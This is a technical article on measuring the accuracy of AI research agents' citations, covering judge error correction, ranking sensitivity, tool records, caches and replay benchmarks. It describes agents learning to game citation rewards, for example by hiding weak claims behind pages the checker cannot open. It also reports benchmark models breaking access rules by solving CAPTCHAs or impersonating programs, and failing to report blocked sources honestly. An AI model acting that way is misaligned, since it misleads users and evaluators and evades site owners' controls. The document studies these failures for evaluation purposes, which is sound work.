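Uncertainty in the judge's error rates also makes the corrected score uncertain. Suppose the judge assesses 1,000 of the agent's pairs, and people label 200 others, half correct and half incorrect, to measure the judge's error rates. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues then gives the corrected score of 80% a margin of about 10 points either way. If people checked 200 randomly chosen pairs without any judge, the margin would be 5.5 points. If every page were complete, the corrected judge would have a margin of 4.5 points, which is better than the people alone.

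Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on using the same human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

There are more efficient ways to combine human and machine verdicts, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studies. One of them, PPI++, starts from the hand-checked sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

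$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the share of the sample that people found correct, and the bracket is the judge's acceptance rate on all pairs minus its rate on the sample. Suppose people find 79% of 200 random pairs correct, and the judge accepts 62% of the same pairs but 63.4% of all pairs, so the sample was slightly harder than average. With λ at 0.4, the estimate is 79% + 0.4 × 1.4%, or about 79.6%. The method chooses λ to reduce the variance, so λ is close to 0 when the judge is poor.

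This suits citation checks well, because unreadable pages can stay in the sample. The program records the judge's verdict on them as "not support", and people find out what the pages contain. The evaluator doesn't need to know which pages were teasers. But the labelled pairs must come from the agent under test, so every new agent requires more labelling.

### Sharing one correction between two agents

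A judge's error rates can differ between agents, so rates measured once may not apply to every agent. Suppose there are two agents, and 80% of each agent's citations are correct. Agent A cites open government pages, where the judge accepts 96% of correct citations. Agent B cites newspapers, where the judge accepts only 60% of correct citations because of paywalls. The judge accepts 5% of incorrect citations from either agent.

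| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Uncorrected score | 77.8% | 49.0% | 28.8 points |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 99.7% | 60.3% | 39.5 points |

Correcting both agents with the same error rates widens the false gap, because it divides the gap by a *J* of 0.73. Using each agent's own error rates would give 80% for both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real results. It compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but a judge built on Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points worse. The shared correction increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09)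 than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

In mathematics the two models were almost tied, and the judge's error rates for them did not differ clearly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A large difference is a warning against sharing the correction, but Fiedler does not treat a small one as enough to justify sharing it.

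The judges in this experiment didn't need to fetch web pages, so the figures don't measure how often paywalls reverse a ranking. But a judge's error rate differs between agents that cite different kinds of sites, even if the judge reads equally well for both.

### How much does it take to change a ranking?

Even a large error doesn't change the ranking if it affects every system's score equally. Two systems switch places when the error favors the worse one by more than the true gap between their scores.

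Many published gaps are small enough for this error to change the ranking. In the original FACT results, Google's agent scored 81.4% and OpenAI's 78.0%. Suppose the program counted unreadable pages as unsupported, and that those pages actually supported the agents' claims as often as the readable ones did. If the checker could read all of Google's pages but only 95.8% of OpenAI's, the two agents were equally accurate. If it could read even fewer of OpenAI's, OpenAI's agent was more accurate. Du and colleagues didn't publish the share of pages the checker could read for each agent. In CiteTrace, that share differed by as much as 40 percentage points between different companies' models.

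Rao and colleagues provide a rare example of published data that show how the treatment of one website affects a comparison. Their ExpertQA experiment measured the share of addresses that didn't resolve, not whether pages supported claims. GPT-5.1 gave 15,273 Reddit addresses, 18.2% of its total, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 166 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none. Reddit limits how many requests a program can make, so most of its replies didn't show whether the pages existed. The researchers opened some by hand, found that they worked, and counted all of them as live. They also calculated the results under two other rules.

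| Treatment of Reddit addresses | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as live | 8.5% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Left out | 10.4% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Counted as non-resolving | 26.7% | 9.4% | 4.9% |

Counting the Reddit addresses as live puts GPT-5.1 ahead of Claude. Leaving them out puts it behind, and counting them as dead makes it look almost three times as bad. The best evidence favours counting them as live, since nearly all the rate-limited pages in the later audit opened in a browser. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1's 8.5% is only 0.4 points wide because it reflects the number of addresses but not the choice of counting rule, which can move the figure by 18 points.

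Claude would look worst if 403 replies, which the researchers didn't count as failures, were included. Its failure rate would rise by 17.0 points to about 26.4%. GPT-5.1 had a smaller share of 403 replies, so its rate would be at most about 25.5% if Reddit still counted as live. The order of the two models therefore depends on which kind of refusal the evaluator treats as a dead link.

### The "unknown" links

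When the three models checked their own links with urlhealth, Gemini had the highest share of live links, 88.9%, followed by Claude with 79.3% and GPT-5.1 with 78.0%. Most of the remaining links were classified as "unknown", which covers refusals, timeouts and other unclear replies, rather than as dead or probably invented. Unknown links made up 10.3% of Gemini's links, 20.2% of Claude's and 19.7% of GPT-5.1's.

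All rows in this table except the last are calculated from the published shares. The last row uses the earlier audit, in which 86.5% to 91.5% of each model's unknown addresses were live or blocked.

| Treatment of unknown links | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not live | 88.9% | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| Dropped | 99.2% | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Counted as live | 99.2% | 99.5% | 97.7% |
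| Divided according to the audit | 97.8% | 97.8% | 95.5% |

Gemini's lead of almost 10 points over Claude disappears in every row but the first. The lead seems to come mainly from a difference in how often the two models cited sites that block automated requests. GPT-5.1 stays slightly behind in all four rows, so its place in the order is more secure.

The last row is a rough estimate, because the audit counted block pages as live and sampled addresses from the main experiment, where the models didn't have urlhealth. It is still better than treating all the unknown links alike.

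The choice of score can matter as much as the treatment of unknown links. Claude gave almost twice as many links per question as Gemini, so it had 14.6 confirmed live links per question, compared with 8.6 for Gemini. An evaluator who ranks systems by the number of working links would put Claude first without changing any label.

### What if the score is a training reward?

Developers can also use citation scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A scoring error that would only misrank an agent in a benchmark could change which sources the agent cites if the score is used as the reward.

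Suppose the reward program reopens each cited link and gives 0 if it can't read the page. An agent can cite a journal article that supports its claim 90% of the time but that the program can open only 40% of the time, or a blog that supports the claim 70% of the time and that the program can open 95% of the time.

| Source | Supports the claim | Program can open it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
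| Journal article | 90% | 40% | 0.36 |
| Blog | 70% | 95% | 0.67 |

Training would favour the blog, even though the journal is the better source. The agent would only have to repeat the choices that earned more reward. It wouldn't need to know anything about the reward program or intend to deceive it.

Dropping unreadable pages from the reward would create the opposite incentive. A report with eight sound citations and two doubtful ones would score 80% if the program could open every page and the doubtful two failed. It would score 100% if the doubtful two cited pages the program couldn't open, because they wouldn't be counted. An agent could therefore learn to attach its weakest claims to locked pages. This may make dropping the worse rule for training, even though it is often better for estimating accuracy.

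These effects are inferences from the scoring rules, and no published experiment seems to have tested them. Several recent training methods would largely avoid them because they judge citations against text the agent already has.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, train agents to answer questions that require several linked facts. Their program extracts up to 20 cited URLs from the final answer, a limit that stops the agent from raising its reward by citing many pages. It then collects the matching text from the record of the agent's own work, including search extracts, opened pages and passages the agent found by keyword. An LLM judge checks whether this text supports each required fact. The citation part of the reward has a weight of 0.3 and counts only if the final answer is correct.

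*DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training deep research models, keeps a store of text extracts, each with an identifier that the model uses in its citations. Its citation reward is

$$r = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

*R*<sub>fmt</sub> is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the store. *F*<sub>1</sub> combines recall and precision for each claim, and the bar means an average over claims. For a claim with citations, the judge gives 1 if the cited extracts fully support it, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't support it. *DEEPRUBRIC* also gives its judge the cited extracts, and a claim that needs a citation but lacks one gets a recall of 0.

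*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a passage originally cited. The reward is 1 if the model selects that paper and 0 otherwise, so computing it doesn't require any page text. This works when the original citation is known, but an open-ended research report has no recorded list of correct sources.

An agent trained by any of these methods gains nothing directly from citing a page that a later checker can open. It may still learn to prefer pages that its own tools can read, though this too is an inference. Zhang and colleagues' agents open pages through Jina and receive the first 10,000 characters. If a publisher blocks Jina, the agent can cite at most a search extract, which gives the judge less text and probably earns a lower reward. A preference for pages the agent can read is more defensible, since an agent should cite what it has read, but it could steer the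 agent away from subscription journals.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a released agent was trained with a reward that reopened links. *Autonomous Research Agents* observes that developers typically release the model and its training data but not a version of the reward that others can run.

Researchers who study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, sometimes build a detectable loophole into the training environment and measure how often the model uses it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that this can't work for fake citations, because a model can invent a reference anywhere without a planted opportunity. The reward program's access to pages is easier to manipulate. A researcher could train two agents on the same saved collection of pages and, for one of them, block the reward program from reading a randomly chosen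 half. If that agent then cites the readable half more often than the other agent does, the difference comes from the reward.

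## How can a checker see the page the agent saw?

A training program has the agent's copy of the page because it runs the agent. Someone who checks a finished report needs a saved copy or a way to recreate what the agent saw.

| Remedy | What the checker gets | Main cost | Whom the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved quotation | The passage behind the claim, without its context | Very little | The agent's developer |
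| Full tool record | All the text the agent's tools returned | Access to the tools, and some storage | Whoever kept the record |
| Shared fetcher or cache | The same copy the agent read | The agent has to use the evaluator's tools | The evaluator |
| Fixed collection of pages | The same document, at any later date | No live pages | Whoever built the collection |
| Replayed server replies | The server's original reply, including a refusal | Recording every reply in advance | Whoever made the recording |
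| Archive, preprint or subscriber | Another copy, which may differ | Searching, or a person's time | The archive, repository or person |

### Saved quotations and tool records

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early model that answered questions by browsing the web, had a command for quoting a page. When the model used it, the browsing program saved the extract with the page's title and domain, and the people who later judged the answers could see these extracts. In the bus example, a saved quotation of paragraph nine would show where the 12% came from, even though the article is behind a paywall. The program has to save the quotation directly from the page, because the model might invent a quotation if it wrote one itself.

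A quotation leaves out its context. If the next sentence in the article explained that the 12% excludes night buses, a checker with only the quotation would wrongly pass a claim about all buses.

A checker can read the page the agent saw in a full tool record. For each request, the record holds the time, the address requested, the final address after any redirects, the status code and the returned text. It can also hold a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character changes. The text takes little storage space. The CiteTrace crawler kept at most 50,000 characters per page, so the text of all 231,105 pages that Seo and colleagues retrieved would take up less than 12 GB if it were plain English.

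The text may change on its way from the page to the model, so the record should cover each stage. *PatchScout* (2026) includes a test of DeepResearcher-7B, an open agent whose browser passes each page to a second model. The agent reads that model's summary. The researchers logged every tool call and everything the tools returned. An evaluator who kept only the summaries could tell whether the agent followed them, but not whether they matched the pages.

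Records can also show why an agent failed. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, tested an open-source agent from Hugging Face that often reported it couldn't find the information. Its logs showed that many of these failures came from badly formatted tool requests or errors in code the agent had written. Someone who saw only the final answers could have mistaken these failures for access problems.

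### What the companies' tools return

An evaluator who builds an agent with a company's search tools can save only what those tools return. The table is based on four developer documents: Anthropic's *Web search tool* and *Web fetch tool* (the latter in a version from the time of Claude 4.6), Google's *UrlContextResult* and OpenAI's guide to web search.

| Tool | What the developer receives about a source |
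|---|---|
| Anthropic, search | Address, title, date of last update, encrypted content, and quotations of up to 150 characters |
| Anthropic, fetch | The page's text or PDF, its address and the time of retrieval |
| Google, URL context | The address and a status: success, error, paywall or unsafe |
| OpenAI, search | Actions such as searching or opening a page, and the address and title of each citation |

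Anthropic's fetch tool is the most useful of these for a checker. It returns the page's text and, when citations are on, the positions of the first and last characters of each cited passage. But the tool may return a cached copy, so the retrieval time doesn't prove that the page had that text then. The result also lacks the site's status code. When a fetch fails, Anthropic's own reply still has the code 200 and describes the error in its body.

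Anthropic's search tool encrypts the content of each result it gives the developer. The 150-character quotation is readable but may be too short to support the whole claim. In Anthropic's example, Claude states that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The quotation gives the date but stops before the place, so it supports only half of the claim.

The evaluator may be able to get around the encryption by asking Claude to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the evaluator continues the conversation and sends the encrypted content back, Anthropic's servers decrypt it for Claude. But Claude would be checking its own work, and nobody else could confirm the quotations.

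In newer versions of the search tool, Claude can write code that filters the results, and it then reads only the code's output. An evaluator who judges a claim against the full results may therefore credit the agent with a passage that the code had removed. The evaluator should save the code's output as well as the search results. A developer can also set the tool to leave the filtered results out of the reply, but an evaluator should avoid that setting.

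Google's status labels would help a checker tell paywalls from other failures if they were reliable. In *Error from testing URL Context Tool*, a post on Google's developer forum, sseo reported requesting a Reuters article and getting "error", although a reply suggested that the page was probably behind a paywall or some other restriction. The amount of text can also vary. In a small test described in *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy requested the same YouTube address three times and got about 22% more tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the third, possibly because some requests used a cache and others a live fetch.

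OpenAI's *Input Items* lists two optional fields that developers can request in addition to the default output, `web_search_call.results` and `web_search_call.action.sources`. Before running a benchmark, an evaluator should inspect both on a few test questions to see whether they contain the text the model received or only a list of addresses, which would be much less useful.

Finished research products usually reveal less. *PatchScout* reports getting no statistics on tool calls from Claude's Deep Research and only a total token count from Gemini's. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini Deep Research gives the addresses it visited and summaries of what it retrieved. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing* reports getting only the report and its links, so what a product reveals may depend on the interface or the date. Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available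 agent, provides its search queries and the pages it retrieved. At present, the agents that are easiest to check properly are mostly open, but many people use closed ones.

### One cache for the agent and the checker

If the agent and the checker read through the same cache, they get the same text regardless of location or paywalls. *Web$hell* (2026), a set of web tools for agents, has most of the features this would need. It fetches the top search results, converts them into a structured form and stores them, and it reports any fetch that ended in a 404 or a CAPTCHA. If the agent clicks something that changes a page, the tool logs the click and saves the new state separately, so the earlier one stays readable. A checker could use the same store to see a table that appeared only after the agent had opened a tab.

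*Mind2Web 2* also has a cache, but the agents never read from it. After collecting the answers, the evaluators' program opens every cited address in a browser and saves the text and a screenshot. It handles PDFs as well as ordinary pages. The cache ensures repeated checks use the same copy, and it records prices and other changing facts close to the time of the answer. It can't show what an agent saw earlier, from another country, or through a search index.

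The benchmark's researchers found that a small number of sites blocked the program. A person can open such a page with one click, complete any human-verification step and replace the bad copy with the real page. Pages that stay unreadable still count against the agent, because the LLM judge must treat an inaccessible page as not supporting the claim. The manual step therefore affects scores, so it would help to know how many pages people replaced for each system.

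The checker and the agent can share a cache only if the evaluator supplies the agent's tools. An evaluator can do this with a model that lets developers connect their own tools, but it changes what the evaluation tests. OpenAI's model with a university's fetching program isn't the same product as OpenAI's Deep Research, and it may lose access to licensed articles or to sites that admit only verified bots. The results would show how well the model uses sources, but not how accurate the commercial product's citations are.

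### Fixed collections

An evaluator can also replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp.

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages containing the evidence. It succeeded for 1,142 questions.
2. They downloaded the pages and dropped 137 questions because they couldn't get at least one of the pages. Some of these addresses were invented, and others resisted scraping.
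3. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and marking the supporting passages. This left 830 questions.
4. The researchers added other pages on similar subjects to make the search harder, for a total of 100,195 documents.

Every agent searches the same documents, and a checker can open any of them years later. But by default, a search returns only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each of five documents, and the documents average 5,179 words. A judge that reads the whole document could credit an agent with a fact it never received, so the evaluator still needs a record of the extracts each search returned.

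A fixed collection also allows experiments that the live web doesn't. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 two different search methods over the same documents. With an older method that matches keywords, 31.9% of the documents it cited were ones people had marked as evidence. With a newer method that matches meaning, 52.4% were. Since only the search method changed, it caused the difference. This measure shows whether the agent cited a relevant document, but not whether the document supports a particular sentence.

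*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) lets agents search saved web pages instead of the live web. It has two collections of English pages, one of about 87 million popular pages from 2022 and one of more than 180 million from a December 2024 crawl. An agent searches with one command and cites the pages' original addresses. A second command takes an address and returns the text saved in the crawl. The researchers added it because the live page may have changed or disappeared since the crawl, and a checker who uses it gets the same version as the agent. The service doesn't log searches unless the user agrees, so an evaluator has to record separately which documents the agent received.

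These collections remove most access problems, but they also remove things an evaluator may want to measure. *BrowseComp-Plus* took the questions for which o3 had found evidence and dropped 12% of them because some pages couldn't be downloaded, so the remaining questions favour sites that are easy to scrape. A collection from 2024 can't be used to test questions about this week's prices, and *Mind2Web 2* found that agents were particularly weak on tasks that needed real-time information. An agent also can't run into a paywall or cite a private forum, so its score is little evidence of how it copes with either.

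Collection size is becoming less of a limitation. *CORE* (2026) tested agents on a collection of more than 553 million documents, which its builders assembled independently of the questions. Ning and colleagues found that research systems did about as well with their service as with commercial search. That is encouraging for general questions, but it doesn't show that the service would work as well for recent news or subjects where most sources are behind paywalls.

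### Replaying the server's replies

A recording of the server's replies can preserve access barriers as well as pages. For *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 180 real barriers from 121 hosts, 20 of each of nine kinds, including paywalls, logins, human-verification tests, bot rules and dead links. They used public sources, such as links that Wikipedia editors had marked as dead. They captured each target page in October 2026, and their system replays the recorded replies at the original addresses, along with the sites' robots.txt rules and an imitation web archive, so every agent meets the same barrier even if the site has since changed its rules.

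When a user's request links to the blocked page, the agent should do one of three things, depending on what else is available.

- If it can reach a copy of the same version, such as an archived page, it should answer from that.
- If it can reach only another version, such as a preprint, it may use it but must tell the user.
- If it can reach neither, it should give no answer and explain what blocked it. If only the user can open the page, it should ask the user for help.

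The agent fails if it breaks an access rule, for example by solving a CAPTCHA, extracting text hidden behind a paywall or pretending to be a different program.

The researchers tested 13 models. These are some of the results on the recorded barriers.

| Model | Overall success | Found a legitimate source, where one existed | Reported honestly, where none existed | Broke an access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
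| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 80.6% | 71.6% | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.1% | 80.7% | 47.8% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 43.8% | 71.6% | 22.2% | 42.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 63.4% | 70.1% | 61.2% | 17.7% |

Claude Haiku and MiniMax found legitimate sources equally often, but MiniMax was much worse at reporting when there was none. The recorded tasks have no version without the barrier, so these figures don't show how much the barriers lowered success. A separate set of 675 tasks on invented websites includes both versions, and average success was 89.4% without barriers and 43.7% with them.

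Each version of a document on the invented websites also contains a different value for the requested fact, so an evaluator can tell from the answer which version the agent used. In the bus example, an evaluator could put 12% in the newspaper article, 14% in an early draft and 9% in an article about another city. An agent that answered 14% would have used the draft, regardless of which source it cited.

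*AgentHeal* tests agents, but an evaluator could use the same recordings to test a citation checker. Since the researchers know what each reply really is, they could measure how often a checker mistakes a paywall for an article or treats a refusal as evidence that the page was invented. Some checkers would also break the benchmark's access rules. For instance, the link test by Rao and colleagues sends a header that imitates an ordinary browser.

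Replay works only for recorded requests. If an agent follows a link outside the recording, the system has nothing to return. Liu and colleagues also note that their snapshots can't reproduce the changing search rankings of the live web. This matters less for a citation check, because the checker needs only the pages the agent requested.

### When the checker has to use another copy

If a report already exists and nobody kept the agent's copy of the page, the checker can look for a substitute. The *AgentHeal* categories are a good guide to how much the checker can prove with a substitute.

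| Substitute | If it supports the claim | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, such as a university's deposit of the published paper | The citation is supported | The citation is unsupported |
| Another version, such as a preprint or an older page | The work probably supports the claim | The checker can't tell, since the versions may differ |
| Look-alike, such as another article on the same subject | No verdict on the citation | No verdict on the citation |

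An archived snapshot can belong in either of the first two rows, depending on how much the page changed between the agent's visit and the snapshot. The checker should choose the snapshot closest in time to the agent's visit and make sure it isn't a teaser too.

With a preprint, the checker should look for the specific number. A match is a good sign that the agent read the preprint, though the journal article may give a different number. If the checker can open only the preprint, it should report that the preprint supports the claim and that the cited version remains unchecked.

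Programs may not be good at choosing substitutes. On *AgentHeal*'s invented websites, the models correctly handled only 31.9% of the tasks where other versions or look-alikes competed with the best source. *AgentHeal* deliberately ranked look-alikes high in the search results, so models would probably do better on the real web. Giving DeepSeek's model the access rules and telling it to describe how each substitute related to the original raised its score on these tasks from 50.6% to 64.3%. That is still too low for an evaluator to accept a program's substitutes without checking some of them.

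A person with a subscription is slower but can usually open the full article at the cited address. Checking by hand is the best fallback for newspapers and journals, and it also suits the random samples used to narrow the range of possible scores. However, the person sees the article as it appears to a subscriber in one country on the day of the check, which may differ from what the agent saw.

### Can the checker trust the agent's record?

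The agent's copy comes from the party under test. A developer who wants a high score could edit the saved text or submit only the records that look good. Most developers probably wouldn't, but a benchmark that affects sales shouldn't depend on their honesty.

If the developer publishes hashes of the saved pages when the agent finishes, before anyone chooses which citations to check, nobody can change the text afterwards without detection. But a hash can't show that the text was genuine in the first place. The evaluator can test that by fetching some openly available pages from the same record and comparing them with the saved copies. If those match, the copies of locked pages become more believable, though a developer could still have altered only the locked ones.

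It is safer for the evaluator to keep the record. The evaluator can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the web and saves the replies. Liu and colleagues did this when they tested a model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They replaced its built-in web tools with their own and sent its remaining traffic through a logging proxy.

A proxy changes the agent's network address, so a site that admits the developer's verified bot might block the same agent when it connects through the proxy. A proxy also can't record pages that a company's own servers fetch. If the agent calls Anthropic's or Google's search tool, the evaluator's proxy records only the exchange with that company.

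Cryptography could let a developer keep the record and still prove that it is genuine. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't provide this proof because the website and its visitor share the same secret keys, so the visitor could write a false page, encrypt it and present it as the website's reply. Protocols such as TLSNotary split the visitor's keys between the visitor and an independent verifier, so the visitor can't forge a reply without the verifier's help. The visitor can later reveal one passage while hiding the rest.

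This takes extra computing, and the verifier has to take part during the fetch, so nobody can add the proof to an old report. The proof also covers only what a server sent, not what remained after text extraction or whether the model read it. For a search extract, that server belongs to the search company, so the proof would show that the company returned the sentence about the 12%, but not that the newspaper had published it. I doubt many benchmarks need this, since an evaluator's own log would be enough for most of them.

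### Sharing the saved pages

Other researchers can't repeat a check without the text the agent saw, but publishing that text may be unlawful. A complete record would include full newspaper and journal articles that belong to their publishers. It could also include private material if the agent worked in a browser where the user had signed in to a forum or email account.

Seo and colleagues left the page text out of the CiteTrace release, so anyone who wants to repeat their judgements has to fetch the pages again. Users of *DeepResearchGym* can access one of its collections immediately but must sign a research licence for the other. Such a licence wouldn't cover private pages, so an evaluator should remove them from the record or never include them.

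A compromise is to publish the page's address, the time the agent fetched it, a short quotation and a hash of each paragraph, and to keep the full text for auditors who agree not to share it. A subscriber could then open the bus article, compute the hash of paragraph nine and confirm that it matches the published one. Hashes of whole pages are less useful, because a new headline in a sidebar would change them.

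### Why the checker needs both copies

A checker needs the agent's copy to tell whether the claim matches what the agent received, and the live page to tell whether a reader who follows the link will find the evidence.

| Agent's copy | Page at the cited address | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Supports the claim | A sound citation that a reader can verify |
| Supports the claim | Complete, but doesn't support it | The page changed, the site sent a different version, or the agent cited the wrong address |
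| Supports the claim | Unreadable or incomplete | The agent reported its source correctly, but this checker can't verify it |
| Doesn't support the claim | Supports the claim | The agent guessed, remembered the fact or read it elsewhere |
| Doesn't support the claim | Doesn't support the claim | An unsupported citation |

A checker that scores against only one copy can't distinguish some of these rows. If it uses only the live page, the third row looks like missing data or a failure, while using only the agent's copy makes that row look the same as the first.

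### A record for one citation

The following invented record is for the claim that bus ridership in the city rose by 12% in 2024. The agent cited the newspaper's article after reading an extract from a search index.

| | Agent's copy | Checker's copy | Subscriber's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 3 November 2026, 10:14 | 10 November 2026, 09:02 | 11 November 2026, 15:40 |
| Obtained through | Search tool's stored copy | Headless browser in a UK data centre | Signed-in browser in the UK |
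| Final address | Not provided | Same as cited | Same as cited |
| Status code | Not provided | 200 | 200 |
| Type of text | Extract, 104 characters | Teaser, about 280 characters | Full article |
| Supporting passage | Paragraph nine | None | Paragraph nine |
| Hash of that paragraph | 7c1e90 | None | 7c1e90 |
| Verdict | Supported | Can't tell | Supported |

The matching hashes show that the agent's extract and the subscriber's article have exactly the same wording. (Real hashes are much longer.) The evaluator can record that the agent represented its source correctly, and that subscribers can verify the claim but most other readers can't.

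For a whole benchmark, the evaluator can count the verdicts on both copies. Suppose an agent's reports contain 400 citation pairs.

| | Live page supports | Live page doesn't support | Live page unreadable or incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's copy supports | 220 | 12 | 88 | 320 |
| Agent's copy doesn't support | 18 | 20 | 12 | 50 |
| No agent's copy | 14 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 252 | 38 | 110 | 400 |

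Of the 370 pairs that include the agent's copy, the copy supports the claim in 320 (86.5%). Of the 290 pairs where the checker got the whole page, the live page supports the claim in 252 (86.9%). The percentages are almost the same, but they describe different sets of citations. In 88 pairs, the agent reported its source correctly but the checker couldn't confirm it, and in 18 others, the live page supports a claim that the agent's copy doesn't.

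A published result should include this table for each system, along with:

- the readable share, counting only complete pages, and the number of pages that the checker found incomplete, refused or missing
- the rule for scoring unreadable pages, and the range of possible scores, which here is 63.0% to 90.5% for the live pages
- the number of substitutes, divided into same versions and other versions
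- the number of reports without citations, and how the evaluator scored them
- the dates of the agent's work and of the check, the fetching program and its settings, the country it ran from, and the judge
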